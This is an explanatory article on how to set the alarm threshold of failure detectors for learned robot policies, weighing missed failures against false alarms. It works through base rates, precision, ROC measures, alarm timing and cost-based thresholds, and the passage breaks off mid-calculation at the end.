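# Setting the alarm threshold of a robot failure detector: missed failures against false alarms

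## What a failure alarm does and how its errors are counted

A robot failure detector is software that runs alongside a robot's control program and estimates, during a task, whether the task will fail. When the estimate passes a set level, an alarm stops the robot or calls a person. Such detectors matter most for robots that run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements after training on human demonstrations. The most general of these policies, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), also take a written instruction, so one model can attempt many tasks. VLAs still fail often. According to *SAFE* (2025), whose detector later work uses as a standard of comparison, they succeed on as many as 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks they have trained on, and on 30 to 60% at new ones.

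An alarm can interrupt a robot that was doing well (a false alarm) or stay silent while a task fails (a missed failure). Adjusting the threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other.

### From camera image to alarm

An episode is one attempt by the robot at one task, from the start to success, failure or a stop. At each time step, the VLA receives camera images, the instruction and the robot's current state, and outputs a short sequence of movements. To do this, it computes internal features, which are long lists of numbers. The detector in *SAFE* feeds the features from the VLA's last layer to a second, far smaller network, which outputs a failure score, a number that is higher when failure looks more likely. The small network learns from past episodes, each with a single label, success or failure. When the score exceeds the threshold, the detector raises a flag, and either the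 system aborts the task or a person takes over.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* that the score need not be a probability. For example, one version of the SAFE detector produces a value between 0 and 1 at every step and adds the values up, so after 200 steps the score can be anywhere between 0 and 200. Such a score rises even in a successful episode, so a constant threshold would become easier to cross as the episode goes on. The threshold may therefore vary over the episode. Developers usually compute it from a calibration set, a group of episodes that have known outcomes and were not used in training.

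The score can also come from the policy's planned movements instead of its internal features, as in Agia (2026), *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. Many policies plan several steps ahead and replan before finishing those steps, so successive plans overlap in time. Agia's detector measures how far the plans disagree over each overlap and sums the disagreements. The score is high, for example, when a robot keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Because a robot that consistently plans to put a cup in the wrong place does not get a high score, Agia adds a second monitor for such failures, a vision-language model that uses the video so far to classify whether the task is still on course.

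The response to the alarm is a separate choice. Podolinsky and colleagues also train their detector to identify the likely kind of failure, such as a missed grasp, so that the system's operator can choose whether to stop, retry or hand over to a person.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Every episode either fails or succeeds, and the detector either raises an alarm at some point or stays silent, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below come from a hypothetical laboratory test of 100 episodes, half of which failed.

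| | Episode fails | Episode succeeds | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 detected failures | 5 false alarms | 35 |
| No alarm | 20 missed failures | 45 undisturbed successes | 65 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of successful episodes with an alarm, which is 5 of 50 (10%) in this test. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of failed episodes with an alarm, which is 30 of 50 (60%). The miss rate is one minus the detection rate, or 40%. Many papers also report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful episodes without an alarm, which is 75% here.

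The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of episodes that fail, here 50%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are true, here 30 of 35, or 86%. Because precision uses both columns of the table, it falls when failures become rarer, even if the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which each use one column, stay the same.

A false alarm is an alarm in an episode that would have succeeded. False alarms are easy to identify in a test, because the experimenters can let the robot finish and compare the alarm with the outcome. In service, the alarm may stop the robot. A false alarm then causes a needless stop, and nobody can observe how the episode would have ended.

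Many false alarms arise because unusual behaviour does not always mean failure. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) noted in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* that a robot can frequently behave anomalously without ever failing. In one of Agia's experiments, two simulated mobile robots had to close boxes whose size differed from those in training, and the policy succeeded in 41% of attempts. Three detectors that scored how unfamiliar the observations looked caught every failure, but they also raised an alarm in every success. Their 100% detection rate was worthless, since an alarm set to go off in every episode would have matched it.

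### Moving the threshold

Suppose that ten test episodes, five failed and five successful, reach the following highest scores.

- Failed: 0.92, 0.81, 0.64, 0.55, 0.30
- Successful: 0.70, 0.48, 0.35, 0.22, 0.10

With a constant threshold, only the highest score in a run matters, because one crossing is enough to raise an alarm. A threshold of 0.75 catches two of the five failures and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 0.50 catches four failures but raises one false alarm. Catching all five requires a threshold of 0.30 or lower, and at 0.30 three of the five successes also set off the alarm. No threshold separates the failures from the successes, because their scores overlap.

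The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The three settings above are the points (0%, 40%), (20%, 80%) and (60%, 100%). The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. In the example, the failure scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. In simulation, on tasks absent from training, the two versions of the detector in *SAFE* have average AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78.

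The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it measures how well a detector ranks episodes, not how any particular alarm behaves. It also includes parts of the curve that no one would use. Podolinsky and colleagues cut their curve off at a false-alarm rate of 40% because they consider a detector impractical beyond that point. SAFE has a smaller mismatch, because its AUROC uses the highest score of each episode, which corresponds to a constant threshold, while its alarm uses a threshold that varies over time.

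Designers can also change the rule that triggers the alarm. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) computes two scores, which measure how unfamiliar the observations are and how uncertain the policy's actions are. An alarm that requires both scores to cross their thresholds interrupted far fewer successful runs than one that requires either, and it still predicted 91% of failures. Alarming on either score detects more failures and gives earlier warnings, and the paper recommends considering it where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive items.

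### Alarms that come too late

The usual counting rule, which Agia states explicitly, treats an alarm at any time step of a failed episode as a detection. If a robot drops a dish ten seconds into a task and keeps moving its empty gripper until the time limit, an alarm in the last second still counts as a detection, even though the dish has been on the floor for most of the episode. The delay doesn't affect the detection rate or an AUROC computed from each episode's highest score.

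The early detection rate is the share of failed episodes in which the alarm comes no later than the moment the failure begins. Podolinsky and colleagues define that moment as the earliest point at which the responsible mistake becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, they use the time at which a human operator would step in. If the robot is merely too slow, they use the end of the episode.

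Detectors look much weaker when measured this way. Podolinsky and colleagues plotted the early detection rate against the false-alarm rate and averaged it over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On a real robot arm, their own detector scored 48% on tasks it had trained on and 26% on a task it had not, which was the best new-task result of any method they tried on the arm. Alarms sounded at random at the start of episodes would score 20%. The real-robot figures are noisy because each run had only 12 to 14 successful episodes for calibration, but they still give good reason not to assume that a detection is timely.

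Another way to measure timing is the average lag. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) subtract the time of the alarm from the time the failure began and divide by the length of the episode, so a negative value means a late alarm. The version of the SAFE detector that adds up its score was late on average in three of four settings, by 27% of the episode's length in one of them. *SAFE* had reported that its detectors could flag a failure, potentially before it happens. Park and colleagues, who were comparing SAFE with their own method, attribute the delay to the summing, which favours high scores late in the episode. The average lag covers only the failures that the detector caught, and early alarms can cancel out late ones.

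All timing measures depend on labels for when failures begin, and these labels are approximate. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, labeled episodes by inspecting them frame by frame. Park and colleagues and Podolinsky and colleagues used commercial AI models. *ReAP* (2026) used an open model and treats its labels as only an approximate reference.

How much a late alarm matters depends on the failure. Agia argues that erratic movement needs a fast alarm, since the robot may knock things over or end up in a state that is hard to reset, while the alarm for a robot that has stalled or drifted off can come later. Agia's video monitor took 14 seconds on average to return an answer, which would be too slow to prevent a collision but tolerable for a robot standing still.

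### Steps, episodes and hours

A detector produces a score at every time step, and a false-alarm rate means little until one knows whether it refers to steps or to episodes. In one of the simulated benchmarks that Podolinsky and colleagues used, a step lasts 0.4 seconds, so an episode of 40 seconds has 100 steps. Suppose that in successful episodes the score exceeds the threshold at 1% of steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one alarm in an episode would be

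1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the scores at different steps were independent, keeping the rate per episode at 10% would require a rate per step of about 0.1%. Real scores are not independent, because each step resembles the next, so one rate cannot be converted to the other without the data. The rate per episode is 1% if one episode in a hundred stays above the threshold throughout and the others never cross it, but 100% if every episode crosses it for exactly one step.

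Published results differ just as widely between the two units. Ma and colleagues scored the same detectors both ways on LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten long simulated tasks. For one policy on new tasks, a SAFE detector had an AUROC of 0.77 by time step and 0.68 by episode. One version of their own detector, with a different policy, scored 0.75 by time step and 0.51 by episode, which is close to chance. Another SAFE detector scored higher by episode (0.83) than by time step (0.66). Part of the difference comes from what counts as correct. A robot may miss its grasp, try again and finish the task. Ma and colleagues label the steps between the slip and the recovery as failure, so an alarm during those steps is correct when scored by time step but false when scored by episode.

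Because a single high score can set off the alarm, some designs require the score to stay high for more than one step. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above the threshold, so that one noisy frame does not stop the robot. This rule delays the alarm by two frames and misses any true warning that lasts for fewer than three.

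The number of alarms per hour matters most to the people who answer them, and it depends on how much work the robots do. A hypothetical site has 10 robot arms, each running 60 episodes an hour, and 2% of the episodes fail. The detector raises at most one alarm per episode, with a per-episode detection rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10%. In an hour the arms complete 600 episodes, of which 12 fail and 588 would succeed if left alone. The detector catches about 7 of the failures, misses about 5, and raises about 59 false alarms. A single arm with the same detector would produce about 6 false alarms an hour. The hundred-episode laboratory test had the same two rates, but its true alarms far outnumbered its false ones because half of its episodes failed.

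## Estimating the failure rate in service and correcting laboratory results for it

At the hypothetical site with ten robot arms, about 7 of the 66 alarms an hour are true. That is a precision of 11%, compared with 86% in the laboratory test. The difference comes from the base rate of failures. The base rate in service cannot be estimated from a laboratory test, because the experimenters decide how many failures the test contains.

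### Precision from three rates

Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Of N episodes, πN fail, and the detector raises an alarm in πdN of them. The other (1 − π)N episodes would succeed, and the detector raises an alarm in (1 − π)fN of those. In the ratio of true alarms to all alarms, N cancels out:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. For the ten arms, πd is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 and (1 − π)f is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, so precision is 0.012 / 0.110, or 10.9%.

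The rule is easier to apply with odds, the number of failures per success. An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by d/f, which is 6 for this detector. At a base rate of 2%, the odds are 1 to 49 before the alarm and 6 to 49 after it. The table gives results for this detector at four base rates. Its last column gives the false-alarm rate at which half of the alarms would be true if the detection rate stayed at 60%.

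| Base rate | True alarms per 1,000 episodes | False alarms per 1,000 episodes | Precision | False-alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 50 | 86% | 60% |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 12 | 98 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 3 | about 100 | 3% | 0.3% |

As failures become rarer, the number of true alarms falls in proportion, while false alarms level off at about 100 per 1,000 episodes. If a team improves its policy so that the failure rate drops from 2% to 0.5% of episodes, precision therefore falls from 11% to 3% with no change to the detector.

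An alarm with low precision can still be useful. An episode with an alarm is more than five times as likely to fail as an average one, and only 0.9% of episodes without an alarm fail. Whether that justifies 98 needless stops per 1,000 episodes depends on the consequences of a stop.

### The base-rate fallacy

When an event is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if the detector is highly accurate. People tend to overlook this when they hear that a detector is accurate, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Plevris (2024), in *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, describes it for software that looks for cracks in bridges and buildings. Because most structures are sound, false alarms from even a highly accurate model can send out repair crews unnecessarily, and engineers may stop trusting the model.

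In *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson argued that software that watches network traffic for attacks needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, illustrated how low that rate must be with a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets (small units of data) an hour. If the software wrongly flags 0.37% of them, which is close to the best result Erbacher cites, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, each shift would need almost 37,000 analysts. Erbacher adds that the problem is smaller when the software judges whole sessions instead of packets.

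Direct measurements of the effect are rare, because someone has to find out which alarms were true. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had such a case in finance. Their detector searched share-index futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and official calendars revealed which detections were real. They ran it on three sets of time windows:

- On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, every window contained an announcement, and precision was 100%.
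- On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of windows contained one, and precision was 91%.
- On business days 6 to 16, 10.5% of windows contained one, and precision was 18%.

Averaging the precision on Federal Reserve dates and first Fridays would have given an expected precision of 95.5% on the business days, while Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%. The Federal Reserve dates included no empty windows, so they could not be used to measure the detector's false-alarm rate, which was 36%.

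### How laboratory test sets are composed

Robot test sets contain many failures by design. *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed episodes for each of 13 real-robot tasks, which fixed the base rate at 50% regardless of how well the policy worked. Its simulation experiments left out one task, picking up a Coke can, because the policy succeeded in 98% of attempts. That task has a base rate of 2%, the same as at the hypothetical site.

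Podolinsky and colleagues tested their detector, VLA-TuG, on 2,180 episodes from one simulated benchmark, of which 1,258 (58%) failed, and on 399 real-robot episodes, of which 254 (64%) failed. On another benchmark, LIBERO-10, their two policies failed too rarely to provide a useful test, so they obstructed the main camera's view in half of the episodes, which raised the failure rates to 22% and 34%.

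Researchers can also stage the failures. For *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 normal runs of a robot plugging a cable into an electric stove and 50 runs with a deliberate fault. In some of the faulty runs, a person pushed the robot's wrist or the robot held a pen instead of the plug.

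Such choices are reasonable because measuring a detection rate requires failures. At a base rate of 2%, collecting 30 failures for each of 13 tasks would take about 19,500 episodes, compared with the 780 in *SAFE*. If the added failures resemble those in service, they do not distort the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, but they do distort precision and every other measure that combines failed and successful episodes.

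A published result shows the size of the distortion. On simulated tasks that the detector had trained on, Podolinsky and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 10.4%, an early detection rate of 58.1% and a precision of 89.7% for one setting of the threshold. These are averages over 7 of their 14 runs, the ones in which their calibration method accepted a threshold. At a base rate of 2%, the same two rates give

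0.02 × 0.581 / (0.02 × 0.581 + 0.98 × 0.104) ≈ 10%.

About one alarm in ten would be true. This calculation leaves out late alarms, which the reported precision includes. A precision of 89.7% at a base rate of 58% implies that the detector caught about 66% of failures, early or late. Using 66% instead of 58.1% still gives a precision of only about 11 or 12% at a base rate of 2%.

### What operators report from service

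The 2% in these examples is an assumption. Published figures from 2025 and 2026 are little help in replacing it, because companies mostly report volumes, hours or completed shifts rather than failure rates.

Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). These figures are strong evidence of heavy use, but they don't include how many boxes the robots dropped or left for a worker, which is needed to estimate a failure rate.

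The longest autonomous run with published numbers comes from Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots. In May 2026 the company livestreamed its robots sorting small packages for eight hours without human intervention, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that the company let the test continue because the shift passed without a reported failure. Money.bg's *Роботи вършат човешка работа над седмица без спиране* (in Bulgarian) reports that after 200 hours the robots had sorted 249,560 packages without a hardware failure.

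Failure here means a broken robot or a human takeover. It doesn't include packages that land with the barcode facing up, or robots that get stuck and recover. Figure AI says its control system can reset a stuck robot automatically. A detector that predicts failed attempts would therefore face a higher base rate than these reports suggest. Extending a test that was going well also makes the record look better than a fixed-length run would.

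Results from a less controlled setting were worse. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, relays a report on six humanoids that the Chinese company AGIBOT put to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. They handled 1,730 tasks, but only four of the robots finished the shift. One walked out of the store after it could not get around a full rubbish bin, and another could not stock the shelves. The failure rate was 2 in 6, or 33%, per robot shift, and about 0.1% per task if those were the only two failures. Neely gives no count of failed tasks, so the true rate per task may be much higher. In the same week, Xiaomi ran two humanoids through an eight-hour factory shift with no reported malfunctions, but declined to say how many parts they sorted.

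AGIBOT has proposed a measure called Worken, which multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a human worker. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, welcomes the emphasis on autonomous hours because the total time that a robot is switched on can hide frequent interventions and resets. However, even an accurate count of autonomous hours does not give the failure rate per episode.

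A rate per attempt is available for one demonstration. The company Physical Intelligence trained robots on household tasks such as peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out, and the robots succeeded 52% of the time, according to Understanding AI (2026). The company took on these difficult tasks as a challenge, so the 48% failure rate can't be used to estimate how often a robot will fail at routine work once a warehouse has accepted it.

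An operator therefore has to measure its own base rate. The natural starting point is an exception log, which records how often the robot stops, what it does then and who notices. Neely advises buyers to ask a vendor for one.

### Estimating the base rate from logs

The log must use the same definition of failure as the detector's training labels. Podolinsky and colleagues, for example, label an episode as failed if the robot runs out of time, even if it was behaving sensibly. A site that lets a slow robot finish would record the same episode as a success. The log must also include failures that people discover later, such as a wrong item in a sealed box.

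Ideally, the operator gathers the data before enabling the alarm to stop the robot, because an active alarm interrupts many of the episodes that would have failed. If the operator of the ten arms discarded every stopped episode, the remaining log would show a base rate of 0.9% instead of 2%.

Suppose that the log contains k failures in n episodes. The estimate is k/n, and the Wilson interval gives a 95% range around it that works well even when failures are few:

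(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96.

One hour at the ten-arm site might give 12 failures in 600 episodes, for an estimated failure rate of 2% with an interval from 1.1% to 3.5%. Across that interval, precision would range from 7% to 18%. After ten hours, with 120 failures in 6,000 episodes, the interval would run from 1.7% to 2.4% and precision from 9% to 13%, which is narrow enough for most decisions about a threshold.

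If the log contains no failures, the upper limit on the base rate π is about 3/n, where n is the number of independent episodes. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − π)ⁿ, is about 5%. The same rule applies to hours, and a short run leaves the limit high. Xiaomi's two robots worked 16 robot-hours without a reported malfunction, which is compatible with one malfunction every five or six robot-hours. Figure AI's 249,560 packages are much stronger evidence, with a limit of about 1.2 hardware failures per 100,000 packages.

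The rule also applies to false alarms. In the table of base rates, the false-alarm rate had to be 0.3% when 0.5% of episodes fail. Demonstrating such a rate takes about 1,000 successful episodes with no alarms. The real-robot data in *SAFE* contain only 390 successes, so even if none of them raised an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

Both the Wilson interval and the 3/n rule assume that episodes are independent, but in practice failures cluster, which makes the true uncertainty larger than either method indicates. A worn gripper or a delivery of unusually slippery packaging can cause dozens of failures in one afternoon. One remedy is to resample whole days. A program randomly draws as many days as the log contains, allowing repeats, and calculates the failure rate over those days. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.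 A log of three or four days is too short for this method.

Averages over different tasks can also mislead. Huang and colleagues found that 59% of all their detections were false, but that figure did not describe any of their three sets of windows. A robot might spend half its episodes on a task it fails 0.5% of the time and half on one it fails 3.5% of the time. The overall base rate is then 2% and the detector's overall precision is 11%, but its precision is 3% on the easier task and 18% on the harder one. The person who answers the alarm needs the precision for the task in progress.

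The base rate also changes with software updates and new products. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest estimating it with a moving average over recent episodes. Averaging over fewer episodes makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it less precise. At the ten-arm site, a window of 600 episodes adapts within an hour, but its interval is so wide that the estimate could double by chance.

Some sites log alarms but not outcomes. In principle they can still estimate the base rate, because the share of episodes with an alarm, a, equals πd + (1 − π)f, and therefore

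π = (a − f) / (d − f).

With alarms in 11% of episodes, the estimated failure rate is (0.11 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 2%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 9%, the estimate becomes 3.9%, and if it is 11%, the estimate is zero. The method is too sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate to use for rare failures, and recording outcomes for even a few hundred randomly chosen episodes is a better use of effort.

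### What each measure hides

Papers often summarize a detector's performance in a single number. The table below applies four common measures of this kind to the hypothetical detector at two base rates, and to a detector that never raises an alarm.

| Measure | Hypothetical detector, 50% of episodes fail | Hypothetical detector, 2% fail | Silent detector, 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 89% | 98% |
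| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Precision | 86% | 11% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of all episodes that the detector classifies correctly. When 2% of episodes are failures, the silent detector, which never raises an alarm, has higher accuracy than the one that catches 60% of failures. Erbacher similarly rejects accuracy as a measure in security, because harmless packets vastly outnumber attacks and correctly ignoring them has no value.

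Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It does not depend on the base rate, so it can be compared between test sets, but it also does not show that most alarms in service will be false. With 49 successes for every failure, one more missed failure lowers balanced accuracy by as much as 49 more false alarms, a trade-off that may not suit the site. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate either, and it does not show how the detector performs at a particular threshold.

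F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it is low if either is low. It does not count successful episodes in which no alarm sounds, and it changes with the base rate of failure. In a test where half of the episodes fail, an alarm that sounds every time has an F1 of 0.67, almost as high as the hypothetical detector's 0.71.

Grambow and colleagues found large differences between F1 and AUROC. In the cabling task, AUROC was about 0.98 or higher for four of the five kinds of failure. With a threshold based on normal runs alone, F1 for those four ranged from 0.54 to 0.89. With a single threshold that the researchers chose using the failure data, F1 ranged from 0.24 to 0.51.

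Two different problems seem to have lowered F1. When a person pushed the robot's wrist, F1 was 0.54, but a threshold chosen for that failure alone raised it to 0.99, so the scores separated the failure almost perfectly and the original threshold was in the wrong place. For a misaligned plug, even the best threshold gave an F1 of only 0.75. Grambow and colleagues scored short time windows, not whole episodes, and a likely explanation is that windows with a fault were rare in runs that lasted 43 seconds on average, and this low base rate reduced precision within each run.

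The opposite disagreement appeared when a robot polished metal with the wrong sandpaper. The AUROC was 0.14, far worse than guessing, while the best F1 was 0.93. Grambow and colleagues suspect that F1 gives false positives too little weight. If the sandpaper is wrong from start to finish, most windows count as faulty, so an alarm that never stops is right most of the time. It would reach an F1 of 0.93 if 87% of the windows were faulty.

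Researchers disagree about a further option, the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate (recall) for every threshold. Saito and Rehmsmeier, whose 2015 paper Huang and colleagues cite on the role of the base rate, favour it over the ROC curve when positive cases are rare. In the example, with a base rate of 2% and a detection rate of 60%, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% barely moves a point on the ROC curve, but it lowers precision from 55% to 38%, which a precision-recall curve shows clearly.

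McDermott and others dispute that rarity alone is a reason to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve. This area changes with the base rate, so it cannot be compared between test sets with different shares of failures. It also gives the most weight to mistakes among the highest scores, which suits a site that can respond to only a few alarms but not one where a single missed failure could injure someone.

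The disagreement matters less for setting a threshold than for ranking detectors. At a known base rate, Bayes' rule converts each point on the ROC curve into a point on the precision-recall curve, so the two curves contain the same information. A developer can take the detection rate and false-alarm rate at each threshold from the laboratory and calculate precision with the site's base rate. A precision-recall curve drawn directly from a balanced test would show 86% precision when precision at the site would be 11%.

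The definition of each reported rate also needs checking. Erbacher found that some papers use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, and others use it for the miss rate. At the ten-arm site, a false-alarm rate of 10% would be reported as 89% under the first definition.

### Correcting a probability learned on balanced data

Some detectors output a probability of failure, which an operator might want to display next to the alarm. If the detector learned from data in which half of the episodes failed, its probabilities are too high for a site where failures are rare. To correct them, the developer multiplies the detector's odds of failure by the odds of failure at the site and divides by the odds of failure in the training data.

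A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The odds of failure are 1 to 49 at a base rate of 2%, and 1 to 1 in balanced data. The corrected odds are 9 to 49, which is a probability of 9/58, or about 0.16. At a base rate of 0.5%, the same output would mean only 0.04. For a training base rate π₀ and a service base rate π₁, the general formula for a probability p is

p′ = p(π₁/π₀) / [p(π₁/π₀) + (1 − p)(1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)].

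The correction never changes the order of the scores, so the ROC curve stays the same, but a given threshold now means something different. An operator who wants an alarm only when failure is more likely than not has to set the threshold at 0.98 on the laboratory scale, because it takes odds of 49 to 1 to offset the 2% base rate. The corrected value of 0.16 applies only to episodes that score exactly 0.9. Precision for an alarm threshold of 0.9 will be higher, because the alarm also covers every episode with a higher score.

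The formula requires the score to be a sound probability already, so about 90% of laboratory episodes that score about 0.9 should fail. This rules out the version of the SAFE detector that adds up its outputs. Training methods can also shift the starting point, π₀. Podolinsky and colleagues weight their training data so that failure steps and success steps count equally in total, which makes π₀ closer to 50% than to the actual share of failures in the data.

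The correction assumes that only the frequency of failures differs between laboratory and service, so failed and successful episodes each produce the same spread of scores in both places. This is doubtful if the laboratory failures came from staged faults and obstructed cameras, because failures in service may be subtler. New tasks can also change the detector's error rates. An operator can check the result by grouping logged episodes by corrected probability. If the failure rate among episodes near 0.16 is far from 16%, a new base rate alone will not fix the score, and the developer has to recalibrate it on episodes from the site.

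## Putting a cost on missed failures and needless stops

Per 1,000 episodes at the ten-arm site, the alarm catches 12 failures and stops 98 episodes that would have succeeded. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs of a missed failure and a needless stop. Once an operator has put a figure on both, they can calculate the probability of failure at which the robot should stop and compare any threshold with having no alarm.

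### What the two errors cost

The harm from a missed failure varies widely. A robot that drops a cardboard box loses a few seconds, one that keeps pushing against a jam may break its gripper, and the worst missed failures injure someone. Some failures become more expensive the longer nobody notices them. If an arm packs the wrong item, a worker can swap it in seconds while the box is open, but once the box has shipped, the company pays for a return and a second delivery.

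A needless stop wastes the robot's time and the time of the person who walks over, checks the robot and restarts it. The stop may also ruin the task, for example if glue sets while the arm waits, and on a production line one idle arm can hold up the machines after it. Frequent false alarms also make people slower to respond to true ones, and that harm is hard to price.

Both costs must be in the same unit. The examples below assume that a stop costs 1 unit and a missed failure costs 40. If a stop takes three minutes of working time, a missed failure takes two hours.

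### When stopping is dangerous

An arm bolted to a bench usually stays where it is when it stops, so a needless stop mainly wastes time. But a gripper that needs power to hold on will drop its load when it loses power, and an arm that freezes while tilting a jug will keep pouring. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

The danger of stopping a robot is clearest in humanoids, which have to keep moving their joints to stay upright. Industrial safety systems typically brake the joints suddenly. According to RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, the page of a German university project, this would make a humanoid fall uncontrollably and may create a greater danger. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* says that a Category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors at once, may make a walking humanoid fall in a way that is worse than the hazard that prompted the stop. MIT Technology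 Review reports that a study group at the engineering association IEEE considers falling the main safety problem of humanoids.

Standards for a safe stop are still being developed. At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said that humanoids lacked even the basic red stop button (Tech Briefs, 2025). The International Organization for Standardization's committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers industrial robots that could become unstable without power, but excludes the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A Chinese humanoid standard requires a robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation to default to a safe state, such as slowly lowering its arms or freezing in place (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), though freezing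 is safe only if the robot can keep its balance.

The cost of a stop should include the risk that stopping itself causes harm. Suppose that a stop costs 1 unit on its own, that one stop in 200 makes a humanoid fall, and that a fall costs 1,000 units. The average cost of a stop is then 1 + 1,000/200 = 6 units, so an alarm that was worth having on a fixed arm may not be worth having on the humanoid.

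### The probability at which an alarm pays

Let p be the probability that the current episode will fail, corrected for the site's base rate. Let C_miss be the cost of a missed failure and C_stop the cost of a stop. Assume for now that a stop always prevents the failure and costs the same whether or not the episode would have failed.

If the robot carries on, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it stops, the cost is C_stop. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

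p > C_stop / C_miss.

If each stop costs 1 and a missed failure costs 40, the robot should stop when the probability of failure exceeds 2.5%. Of 40 episodes that each have a 2.5% chance of failing, about 39 would succeed without a stop, but the one expected failure would cost as much as stopping all 40.

The rule is a special case of one that the computer scientist Charles Elkan set out for any two-way decision. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends choosing whichever action has the lower expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely outcome. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a needless stop costs A, a stop in a failing episode costs B and an undisturbed success costs nothing, Elkan's threshold is

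p* = A / (A + C_miss − B).

When A and B both equal C_stop, this reduces to C_stop / C_miss.

A common mistake is to set B to zero because a true alarm was the right decision. Elkan found this mistake in a cost table that came with a well-known German credit dataset. In the table, refusing a customer who would have repaid cost the bank 1, and refusing one who would have defaulted cost nothing. But the bank lends no money in either case, so its cash flow is the same and the two costs should be equal. Stopping a robot likewise has a cost whether or not it was about to fail, because someone has to attend to it. The mistake lowers the threshold from 50% to 33% when the miss cost is 2, but only from 2.5% to 2.4% when it is 40.

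At the ten-arm site, 20 of every 1,000 episodes fail. Without an alarm, these failures cost 20 × 40 = 800 units. With the alarm, 110 stops and 8 missed failures cost 110 + 8 × 40 = 430 units. The alarm almost halves the total cost even though 89% of the stops are false alarms.

The alarm prevents 12 missed failures but causes 110 stops, so it breaks even when a missed failure costs 110/12, or about 9.2, times as much as a stop. Below that ratio, using no alarm is better. The break-even ratio is one divided by precision, so it rises as failures become rarer, reaching about 34 at a base rate of 0.5%.

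The 890 episodes without an alarm still contain 8 failures. If a missed failure costs more than about 111 times as much as a stop (890/8), it would be cheaper to stop those episodes too, which in practice means the robot should not do the task unattended.

### Finding the cheapest threshold

The 9.2 figure applies to a threshold with a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold might be worth using when this one isn't. Suppose the same detector could also run at a strict threshold, with a 35% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, or at a loose one, with rates of 80% and 30%. The table gives the cost per 1,000 episodes if 2% of episodes fail and each stop has a cost of 1.

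| Setting | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 40 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Strict | 157 | 547 | 1,327 |
| Original | 190 | 430 | 910 |
| Loose | 350 | 470 | 710 |
| Stop every episode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each price of a miss has a different best setting. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, gives the general result. The cost per episode is

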